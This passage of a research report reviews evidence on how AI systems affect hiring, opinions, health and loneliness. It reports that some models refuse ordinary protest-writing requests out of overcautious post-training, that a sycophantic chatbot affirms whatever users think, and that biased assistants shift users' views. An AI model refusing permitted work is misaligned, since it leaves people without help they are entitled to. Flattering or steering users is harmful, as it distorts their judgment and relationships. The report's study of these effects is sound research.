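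The argument that refusals are editorial choices rests on the developer's own freedom of expression. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expression, though it did not rule on chatbots. A developer that dislikes propaganda may reasonably decline to produce it, and a law forcing it to write whatever users asked for would also seriously restrict speech. The comparison with an editor is weaker when the model works as a writing tool, because readers attribute a protest flyer to the protesters rather than to the developer. An editor also knows what she has rejected and why, whereas a developer may not know that its model treats two kings differently.

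Safety is the most common reason given in the models' advice against protest, and it deserves some weight, since Thai courts have sentenced people to years in prison for insulting the monarchy. The Board stresses that its requests came from Australia, where no such danger exists. But a model reached through a programming interface usually receives only the text of a request, so these models probably had no information about where the user was. The finding that models refuse more often when a request concerns China is also hard to interpret. A model trained to serve the Chinese state would refuse more often, but so might one trained to protect Chinese users from it.

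An audit could test the safety explanation for refusals by stating in the prompt where the user lives. If a model still refuses to write a flyer against the Thai king for a user who says she is in Brisbane, concern for her safety is a poor explanation. Even if she is in Bangkok, the model could warn her about the law and leave the decision to her, since she may understand the danger better than the developer does.

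There is a strong case for calling Chinese models' refusals censorship, because the government publishes its demands, enforces them and checks that models refuse. So far there is little evidence that American models' refusals are compelled. Their refusals to criticise foreign rulers seem to come more from a mixture of slanted training text and overcautious post-training. These refusals still leave the user without the flyer, but developers could largely correct the causes if they tested for them.

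## Experiments on people who decide or write with AI

Many employers leave the final hiring decision to a person. In a survey quoted in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Audits of models alone would matter much less if reviewers reliably corrected the models' bias. Researchers test whether they do by giving people advice with a known bias and comparing their decisions with those of people who got different advice or none.

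### Screening applicants with a biased tool

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist applicants for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. For each vacancy, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two résumés belonged to White men, two to men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one to a man who was plainly unqualified. The other four résumés were about equally strong, so anyone who rejected the unqualified man had to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

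Each participant filled one vacancy without help and three with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI but were set by the researchers. One set of recommendations was balanced, one was moderately biased at a rate taken from three real language models, and one was severely biased. For a high-status job, for example, the severely biased set might recommend both White men and neither of the other candidates. Some participants saw the same biases in the opposite direction.

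For high-status jobs, participants favoured the White applicants 49% of the time when they had no recommendations, and also when the recommendations were balanced. With moderately biased recommendations, the figure was 75% or 25%, depending on the direction of the bias. With severely biased ones it was 90% or 9%. A simple ratio measures how much of the tool's bias got through:

share passed on = gap in people's choices ÷ gap in the recommendations

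The moderately biased recommendations favoured White applicants 73.7% of the time when the bias was towards them and 26.3% when it was against them, a gap of 47.4 points. Participants' choices differed by 50 points, so they adopted essentially all of the bias. Under severe bias, they adopted 81% of it for high-status jobs and 71% for low-status ones. Wilson told the University of Washington that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious, but by this measure participants adopted most of the obvious bias too.

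Scepticism about the tool protected participants from some biases more than others. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, such as White men in well-paid jobs. When the bias contradicted those stereotypes, they changed their choices by 49 points, perhaps because they recognised only the familiar prejudice.

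Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before screening applicants. The test, which some employers use in bias training, measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. Taking it first seemed to shift choices by about 13 points towards applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. None of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, though, so the test is unproven but worth trying again.

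The experiment gave participants little chance to correct the tool. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so following a biased recommendation didn't produce a worse shortlist. Each person also saw only one moderately biased and one severely biased set of recommendations, too few to reveal a pattern that a recruiter might notice after using the same tool for months.

Recruiters also have a reason to trust such tools. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from résumés. Telling reviewers to ignore the AI could remove this benefit along with any bias.

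### When people overrule the model

People correct a model more often when they can see that it is wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had 175 university students diagnose an invented disease by judging whether pictured samples had more dark or light cells. The supposed AI gave the wrong answer for the 10 of 60 samples that had 40% dark cells and the right answer for the rest.

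When the AI's advice was wrong, students who knew nothing about its accuracy misdiagnosed 29% of the samples. Students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misdiagnosed 13%. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased also reduced errors. But in a third, people with AI advice made more errors than people who worked alone, even if they had read the warning.

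Anyone who counted the cells could see that the advice was wrong, but in the hiring experiment either shortlist was defensible, and the bias was visible only across many shortlists. Human review may therefore catch a model's obvious errors but miss a bias in close decisions. Vicente and Matute note that the EU's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas, but that current legislation does not define adequate supervision.

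People may rely less on AI advice when they notice that it is biased. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment with 260 participants in which the recommendations favoured either German or Turkish candidates, and participants relied on them less once they noticed the bias. Earlier studies conflict on whether people generally reduce or amplify a model's bias.

People may also rely less on advice when they have an impression of their own. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose two of six words to describe the character of a stranger in a photograph. Participants judged 24 faces without advice and another 24 with two of the words marked as AI recommendations. The recommendations always matched gender stereotypes for some participants and always contradicted them for others.

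Without advice, participants chose somewhat stereotyped words. Stereotyped advice strengthened this tendency, and advice against the stereotypes reversed it. Calculated with the same ratio as before, the share passed on was about 29% in the first experiment, with 203 people, and 38% in a replication with 191. Both shares are far lower than in the hiring experiment, perhaps because participants had no time limit and could choose any two of the words.

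Allan and colleagues conclude that stereotyped advice spreads more easily than advice that challenges stereotypes. In the replication, participants' choices showed 46% of the bias in the stereotyped advice and 29% of the bias in the opposite advice. But participants were already biased towards the stereotypes, so even if both kinds of advice had shifted their choices equally, they would have ended up more biased in the stereotyped direction. The opposite advice did reverse participants' initial bias. This result is more useful, because it suggests that removing bias from a model can also improve the decisions of people who use it.

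### Learning a bias from a model

A biased tool can also change how people judge cases when they don't have its advice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a small bias from people to a model and then to other people. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labeled the sets "sad" 65% of the time.

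The model amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. Suppose the answers were random except that 53% of them were "sad". A model that also output "sad" 53% of the time would match them in about 50% of cases (0.53² + 0.47²), whereas a model that always output "sad" would match them in 53%. Training for accuracy therefore favours always outputting "sad". When the researchers trained the classifier on labels like these, it output "sad" every time. When they trained it on otherwise accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points. Past hiring decisions are also noisy, so a model that learns to predict them could turn a slight preference into a large one.

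A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased classifier for 300 rounds. In each round they answered first, then saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Their first answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the classifier and 61.4% in the last block of rounds, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers. Another group, who saw other people's answers instead, did not become significantly more biased.

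Part of the effect came from participants' belief that the answers were an AI's. When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as another person's, participants reached only 55.3% in the last block. When they presented human answers as an AI's, participants reached 54.6%, although human answers labeled as human had no significant effect.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results were White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of the generated pictures for 1.5 seconds each, and then repeated the task. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterward. That share did not rise in a group that looked at abstract patterns instead.

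People can learn to be more accurate from a model, as well as more biased. In a task that involved estimating the percentage of dots moving to the right, an accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by 25 points shifted participants' own estimates by only about 2 points, or 5 in a longer follow-up. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was the same.

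The experiments cover one cycle of the feedback loop, from people to a model to other people. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on responses from the more biased participants, so they did not observe whether the bias grows from one model to the next. The experiments also do not establish how long the learned bias lasts. No other group appears to have repeated the whole sequence.

Separate evidence shows that people keep a model's bias for at least a short while. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people who had worked with a biased diagnostic aid kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. In the second of Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments, people who had read no warning still misdiagnosed roughly 28% of the critical samples once the AI was off, compared with 14% for people who had read one. These experiments took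 place within a session of about 15 minutes, so they provide little evidence about a doctor who stops using a tool after a year.

### Suggestions that change what people say

A writing assistant can influence people's opinions through the way it offers to finish their sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language-model assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also more likely to report the assistant's opinion as their own in a survey afterwards.

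Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026. In two experiments with 2,582 people, biased autocomplete suggestions again moved participants' attitudes towards the assistant's position on issues including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions. The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

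The suggestions changed attitudes more than a list of ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. People may persuade themselves when they write a view in their own text. This can't fully explain the change, because Particle.news reports that attitudes also moved among people who did not accept the suggested words. Just reading the suggestions may have influenced them.

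Warning participants about the assistant's bias, before or after the task, did not prevent the shift, although warnings did help in the diagnosis experiments. People can't check a suggestion about the death penalty as they can check a diagnosis, by looking at the cells again, and most participants thought the assistant's suggestions were reasonable. A warning label on a writing assistant therefore probably gives users little protection against being steered.

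A shift of half a point matters more when everyone uses the same assistant, because the biases of different assistants could partly cancel out. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that one shared assistant could sway a whole population's position on a policy. However, the researchers deliberately gave their assistants a strong bias, so the half point doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary products.

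Writing assistants can also affect style, even when nobody has set them to favour a view. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks related to their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, Indian participants wrote in a more Western style and lost some of what made their writing distinctive. The change affected both what they wrote about and how they wrote. The suggestions also increased Americans' efficiency more than Indians'.

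Mixed groups of people and models may keep more variety than models alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only networks lost diversity when revising stories, while mixed networks balanced creativity and diversity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks. This is consistent with the result for Indian writers, because a mixed network can be more varied than a group of models but less varied than a group of people.

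None of these writing experiments measured self-censorship, in which people soften a message or never write it because they believe AI is monitoring them. To test for it, researchers could tell a random half of participants that software will screen their posts, then compare how many people in each half post anything and on which subjects. They would also need a group who expect a human moderator, since people may hold back in front of any reader. The study should also include people who often receive abuse, because moderation might lead them to say more.

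### From one session to a whole society

These experiments are valuable because they randomly assign the recommendations people see. People who choose to rely on a hiring tool may differ from people who don't, but with random assignment, a difference in choices between groups is very likely due to the recommendations. Records of real decisions seldom allow such a clear comparison.

The participants had little at stake, however. Wilson and colleagues paid them $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and nobody got or lost a job. The researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which participants picked the unqualified applicant. A recruiter who has to work with the new employee might read applications more carefully, but one with 2,000 applications and a deadline might rely on the tool even more. It is therefore unclear whether the experiment overstates or understates the problem.

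Effects on individuals also don't simply add up to an effect on society, because outside a laboratory people talk to each other, use several tools and sometimes find out that they were wrong. *Critical human-AI use scenarios and interaction modes for societal impact evaluations* acknowledges that it is difficult to get from individual effects to societal ones, but argues that experiments on individuals are still essential, for instance for deciding how to label AI-generated content.

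*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for bias transmission in a larger population and did not find it. It compared the errors of language models with those of human forecasters across categories of questions. The correlation between the two fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT's release to −0.28 afterwards, whereas it should have risen if people were absorbing the models' biases. The high correlation before the release suggests that the models had learned their biases from people. The paper still warns that a model could entrench a forecaster's existing bias by confirming it. The fall in the correlation does not support that idea, but it does not rule it out either, because the mix of questions may have changed over the same period.

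## Randomised trials of effects on health

Lonely people may talk to chatbots more than other people, and people with worrying symptoms have more to ask about. A survey could therefore find that heavy users are lonelier or sicker even if chatbots had no effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, linked sustained companionship with characters on the service Character.AI to lower wellbeing about a year later. But its participants chose how much to use the service, and only 439 of the 1,182 who answered the first survey answered the second.

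In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who gets the chatbot, so the groups should start out about equally lonely and ill. This holds only for the groups the researchers assigned. If people in the chatbot group choose how long to talk, those who talk more may differ from the rest in how lonely or ill they were at the start, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

### Members of the public with medical questions

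Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten written scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five actions, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

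One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users, which implies a success rate of roughly 45%.

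Participants often failed to identify a relevant condition, for two reasons. First, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in only seven of those did the user mention more symptoms later. Second, when a model did mention a relevant condition, the user left it out of the final answer roughly half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were right, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

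The models made some of the errors. Two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

### Why exam scores did not carry over

Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, whereas a patient has to work out which facts matter and then judge a reply that may mention several illnesses.

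Doctors take a patient's history before making a diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A model that answers a patient's first message without asking any questions skips the step that contributes most to the diagnosis.

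Developers sometimes test models with simulated patients, where a second model plays the person with symptoms. In a test by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When choosing what action to take, simulated patients were nearly always either right in all ten attempts at a scenario or wrong in all ten, whereas real users' answers varied.

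The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates how much accuracy is lost in the conversation. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. They were also paid £2.25 to read about someone else's illness, and a person with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or less clearly out of fear. The comparison with the control group is more important, and it avoids the first problem because both groups were people answering the same questions. In this trial, a chatbot was no better than an ordinary web search and was worse in one respect.

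### Newer systems

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but leave open whether users would benefit. Later studies provide only indirect evidence on this question.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises people how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on written cases. In more than half of the emergencies, the feature recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. When a borderline case mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms, the advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes some of the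 measured failure to how the test posed its questions. Neither paper studied real users, so they can't confirm or overturn the trial's findings.

People with medical training seem to benefit more from using a model than people without it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a model found the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and those without one in 32.4%. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students could probably recognise a good suggestion, which Bean's participants could not, but the two trials also used different models and cases.

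A chatbot could instead take the patient's medical history. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians followed every conversation and could end it under safety rules set in advance. They never needed to, but they corrected the chatbot or added something in up to six conversations. Google's parent company paid for the study, which took place at a single hospital and had no control group. The study supports the safety of a chatbot supervised by a doctor, but most people use chatbots without one.

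### Loneliness and dependence

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice).

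On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. Everybody used ChatGPT, so there was no group of non-users for comparison, and either change could have come from the season or a holiday.

The differences between the assigned conditions were tiny. Voice users were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4, and a little less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those given a free choice, but less dependent. These differences are less reliable than they look because the researchers adjusted them for the time people spent talking, which the assignment itself had changed. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2. At six minutes a day, a text user was therefore unusually keen and a user of the engaging voice was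 typical, but the adjustment treats them as alike.

More worryingly, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the researchers didn't assign those amounts of time, so this result is observational, although the records are good. A participant whose relationship broke up in the second week, for example, might have talked to the chatbot more and also felt lonelier. To test whether heavier use causes these outcomes, researchers would have to assign some people five minutes a day and others an hour.

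Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did assign a dose, but of the model's friendliness rather than of time spent using it. They found the direction in a Llama model's internal state that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking or claiming to have feelings. They then made five versions of the model, from cold to very warm, by adding or subtracting this direction in different amounts. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

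Participants at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Users of the warm versions were still more attached to them, reporting more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger desire for AI companionship in future, both by 6 points. Moderate warmth had the largest effect, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level.

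None of this measurably improved or damaged participants' health. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Comparing the warm and cold versions would miss any effect they share. The team also recruited 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but it did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

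Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, meaning that they came to want the AI more while liking it less. That is lower than the share expected if the two trends were unrelated, which is about 28%, because 68% of participants wanted the AI more over time and 41% liked it less. The randomised comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that one additional person in 23 developed this pattern when given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. The pattern describes trends in ratings over a month and is not a diagnosis.

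### Trials with a group that did not use AI

Two small trials compared companion chatbots with other activities. In the first, by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, nearly 300 new students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI companion or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the second trial, in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

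These trials introduced people to a chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. These participants also saw more people in person, and some described asking family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Their mood did not change. Nobody would notice a change in loneliness of that size in a friend. But if AI use made a whole population lonelier by the same amount, the share of people above a cut-off for severe loneliness would rise from, say, 10% to about 12%.

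The estimate is open to doubt, partly because participants knew which group they were in, and those in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. The final survey was completed by 86% of the 14-day group but only 74% of the one-day group, although the result was similar when the researchers corrected for this. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. If participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted about their AI use, they may have done so about loneliness too.

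How much people benefited from the break did not depend on how much time they normally spent with AI. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy use causes loneliness. But people who had held an account for longer benefited more, which might explain why short trials with new users show so little effect.

A chatbot's effects may also depend on how it behaves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with one of three chatbots or used none. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed whatever the user thought, another was neutral, and the third challenged the user. Satisfaction with real social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, though both groups spent equally long with other people.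 In a separate experiment, 55% of participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three, so a developer that follows users' preferences may end up choosing the chatbot that makes real social contact less satisfying.

### Chatbots built for therapy

The clearest benefits come from chatbots that clinicians designed as treatment. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, built by a team at Dartmouth College, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to get Therabot immediately or join a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 people used Therabot. Symptoms of all three conditions improved more with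 Therabot than on the waiting list.

The Therabot trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform. People on the list know they are not yet getting help, while chatbot users get daily attention and expect to improve. The trial therefore shows that Therabot is better than waiting, but not that it is as good as a therapist or better than a workbook.

The later evidence is more mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of chatbots that deliver a common form of talking therapy. In ten trials with 1,301 people, depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations more with a chatbot than without. At that size, the average person with a chatbot does better than about 66% of the comparison group. The results varied a good deal between trials. In eight trials with 1,161 people, the chatbots had almost no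 effect on anxiety, and the results were similar across trials.

These benefits don't automatically carry over to general chatbots and companion apps, which someone in a crisis at night is more likely to have at hand than a supervised trial. In the Therabot trial, researchers monitored the conversations so they could step in if a participant was in danger or the chatbot replied badly. They also screened applicants, and the three conditions they recruited for did not include psychosis or mania, where a chatbot that agrees with everything could do particular damage. Heinz and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), note that developers have not trained or evaluated companion chatbots to treat clinical symptoms.

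### Clinicians who rely on AI

AI can also affect patients through their doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions with the help of a model. The researchers had not told them that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to accept some of its wrong answers.

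Losing skill is a slower process than trusting the model too much in the moment, and to detect it researchers have to see how doctors perform once the AI is gone. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that, in examinations without the AI, the centres' doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards.

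A drop of that size would mean missed cancers if AI use caused it. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months. In short experiments by Vicente and Matute, people kept repeating a diagnostic aid's errors after it was switched off. This makes a lasting effect on doctors plausible but does not show that it happens.

A trial could randomise clinicians, let half of them work with AI for a year and then test everyone without it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* shows that clinicians can be randomly assigned to work with AI. The trial assigned 52 of 103 clinical officers in Kenya to use a language model and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without, a difference that chance could easily explain. After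 statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this was not significant either. Because the adjustment changed the direction of the result, the safest reading is that the trial found no clear effect.

### Why trials miss rare outcomes

Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 would attempt suicide during the weeks a trial lasts, and that using a certain chatbot doubles this risk. A trial assigns 500 people to the chatbot and 500 to a control group. The expected number of attempts is 0.1 in the chatbot group and 0.05 in the control group. The chance that nobody in either group makes an attempt is:

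0.9998⁵⁰⁰ × 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

So in six trials out of seven, the researchers would see no attempts. A single attempt in the chatbot group would not tell them much either, because even if the chatbot were harmless, a lone attempt would occur in that group half the time. After a trial with no attempts among 500 users, the true risk could still be as high as 0.6%, which is 60 times the normal rate.

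To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 235,000 people in each group. Yet if 100 million people used the chatbot for the same length of time, the doubled risk would mean 10,000 additional attempts. Effects are hard to detect even when the outcome is fairly common. The Kenyan trial had nearly 10,000 patients and a failure rate of about 2%, but its adjusted result was compatible with anything from a 45% fall in the odds of failure to an 8% rise.

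Trials can measure problems that are milder and more common than suicide, such as low mood, and researchers may assume that anything that worsens them also raises suicide risk. This assumption could fail if a chatbot helps most users a little but harms a few badly, because the average result would then improve. Evidence about those few has to come from records covering millions of users and from individual cases, including deaths that families have blamed on chatbots in court.

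## Records of real hiring and welfare decisions

In experiments on hiring with AI, participants who follow a biased tool don't affect whether anyone gets a real job. Vendors, employers and public agencies hold records of what happened to real applicants, but they seldom let outsiders analyse them. The hiring platform pymetrics let Bommasani and colleagues analyse its records. Their study was the first to follow the same applicants across many employers that all used one vendor's screening algorithms.

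The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers over four years. Most of the employers were large companies, and the jobs ranged from warehouse work to financial analysis. Each applicant had a single identifier, so the researchers could see whether someone who failed at one employer also failed at the next. Records from a single employer can't show this, and experiments with fictitious applications don't show which algorithm, if any, assessed them.

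### Disparities that pooling hides

When all positions are pooled, the selection rates for Black and White applicants pass the four-fifths test. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled figures and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues instead tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 positions for the comparison involving Black applicants.

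In 136 of the 772 positions the researchers could test (17.6%), the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Running hundreds of tests produces some false alarms, so they applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. After the correction, 82 positions (10.6%) remained. The researchers couldn't tell from the records whether the 974 positions they couldn't test were fair.

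The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, about 40,000 in total. They had more applicants than average, partly because a gap is easier to detect when more people apply. The same ratio could have gone undetected in a small position, so the figures don't show that large positions were less fair.

Asian applicants faced adverse impact in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of their applications. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. The disparities also varied by occupation. In computing and mathematical jobs, 8 of 48 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 in sales, though more than half of the tested positions had no occupation code.

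About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore undercounted the people and positions affected, and they probably did. But the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race performed differently from those who did not. The researchers also had no data on whether the games predicted job performance, so they could not tell whether the disparities were unlawful.

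### People rejected everywhere

To judge whether systemic rejection was unusually common, the researchers compared its rate with an *independence baseline*, the rate expected if the decisions were independent. They multiplied the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to, then averaged these products over everyone who made the same number of applications.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. The classifiers rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if rejections were independent, the rate would be roughly 0.418⁴, or 3%. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with roughly 0.02% if rejections were independent.

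The figure for ten positions is striking but based on few people. On this platform, 84% of applicants applied only once and 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure represents about 21 people. The evidence is stronger for smaller numbers of applications. Nearly 36,000 people applied to four positions, and about 3,600 of them got no recommendation. The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications the researchers examined.

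The researchers found 42 models that served more than one employer. An applicant scored twice by the same model got the same score both times, but this happened to few applicants. More often, different models used the same stored gameplay, and those that weighted it similarly gave similar results.

The baseline treats all applicants as alike, but some may have been poor candidates for every job they applied to. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of applicants' ability, so they could not tell whether poor candidates or shared errors explained the result.

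For comparison, the researchers used the experiment, described earlier, in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. They treated applications with the same name and main characteristics as coming from one person. The share of these "people" who heard from no employer was close to the share expected if firms decided independently. Among those with 12 applications, for example, it was 4.7%, against an expected 3.7%. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive to centralised screening.

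The economists designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive, which weakens this comparison. Few candidates were weak enough for all the employers to reject. Real applicants differ much more, so human recruiters might also agree on which ones to reject. Some of the 108 firms probably screened with algorithms from various vendors, so the hiring was probably not purely human either. The experiment shows what many separate hiring processes do with similar applicants.

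An excess over the baseline also doesn't measure how hard it is to get an interview. The firms in the experiment called back only about a quarter of applicants, so the baseline for ten applications was 6.4%, which is higher than the 4% who failed everywhere at pymetrics. (A callback is a later step than a recommendation, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.)

### Whether applying more widely would have helped

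Because an algorithm returns the same result for the same data, the researchers could examine what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run their gameplay through its other models. They got results for 939 people and 495 models.

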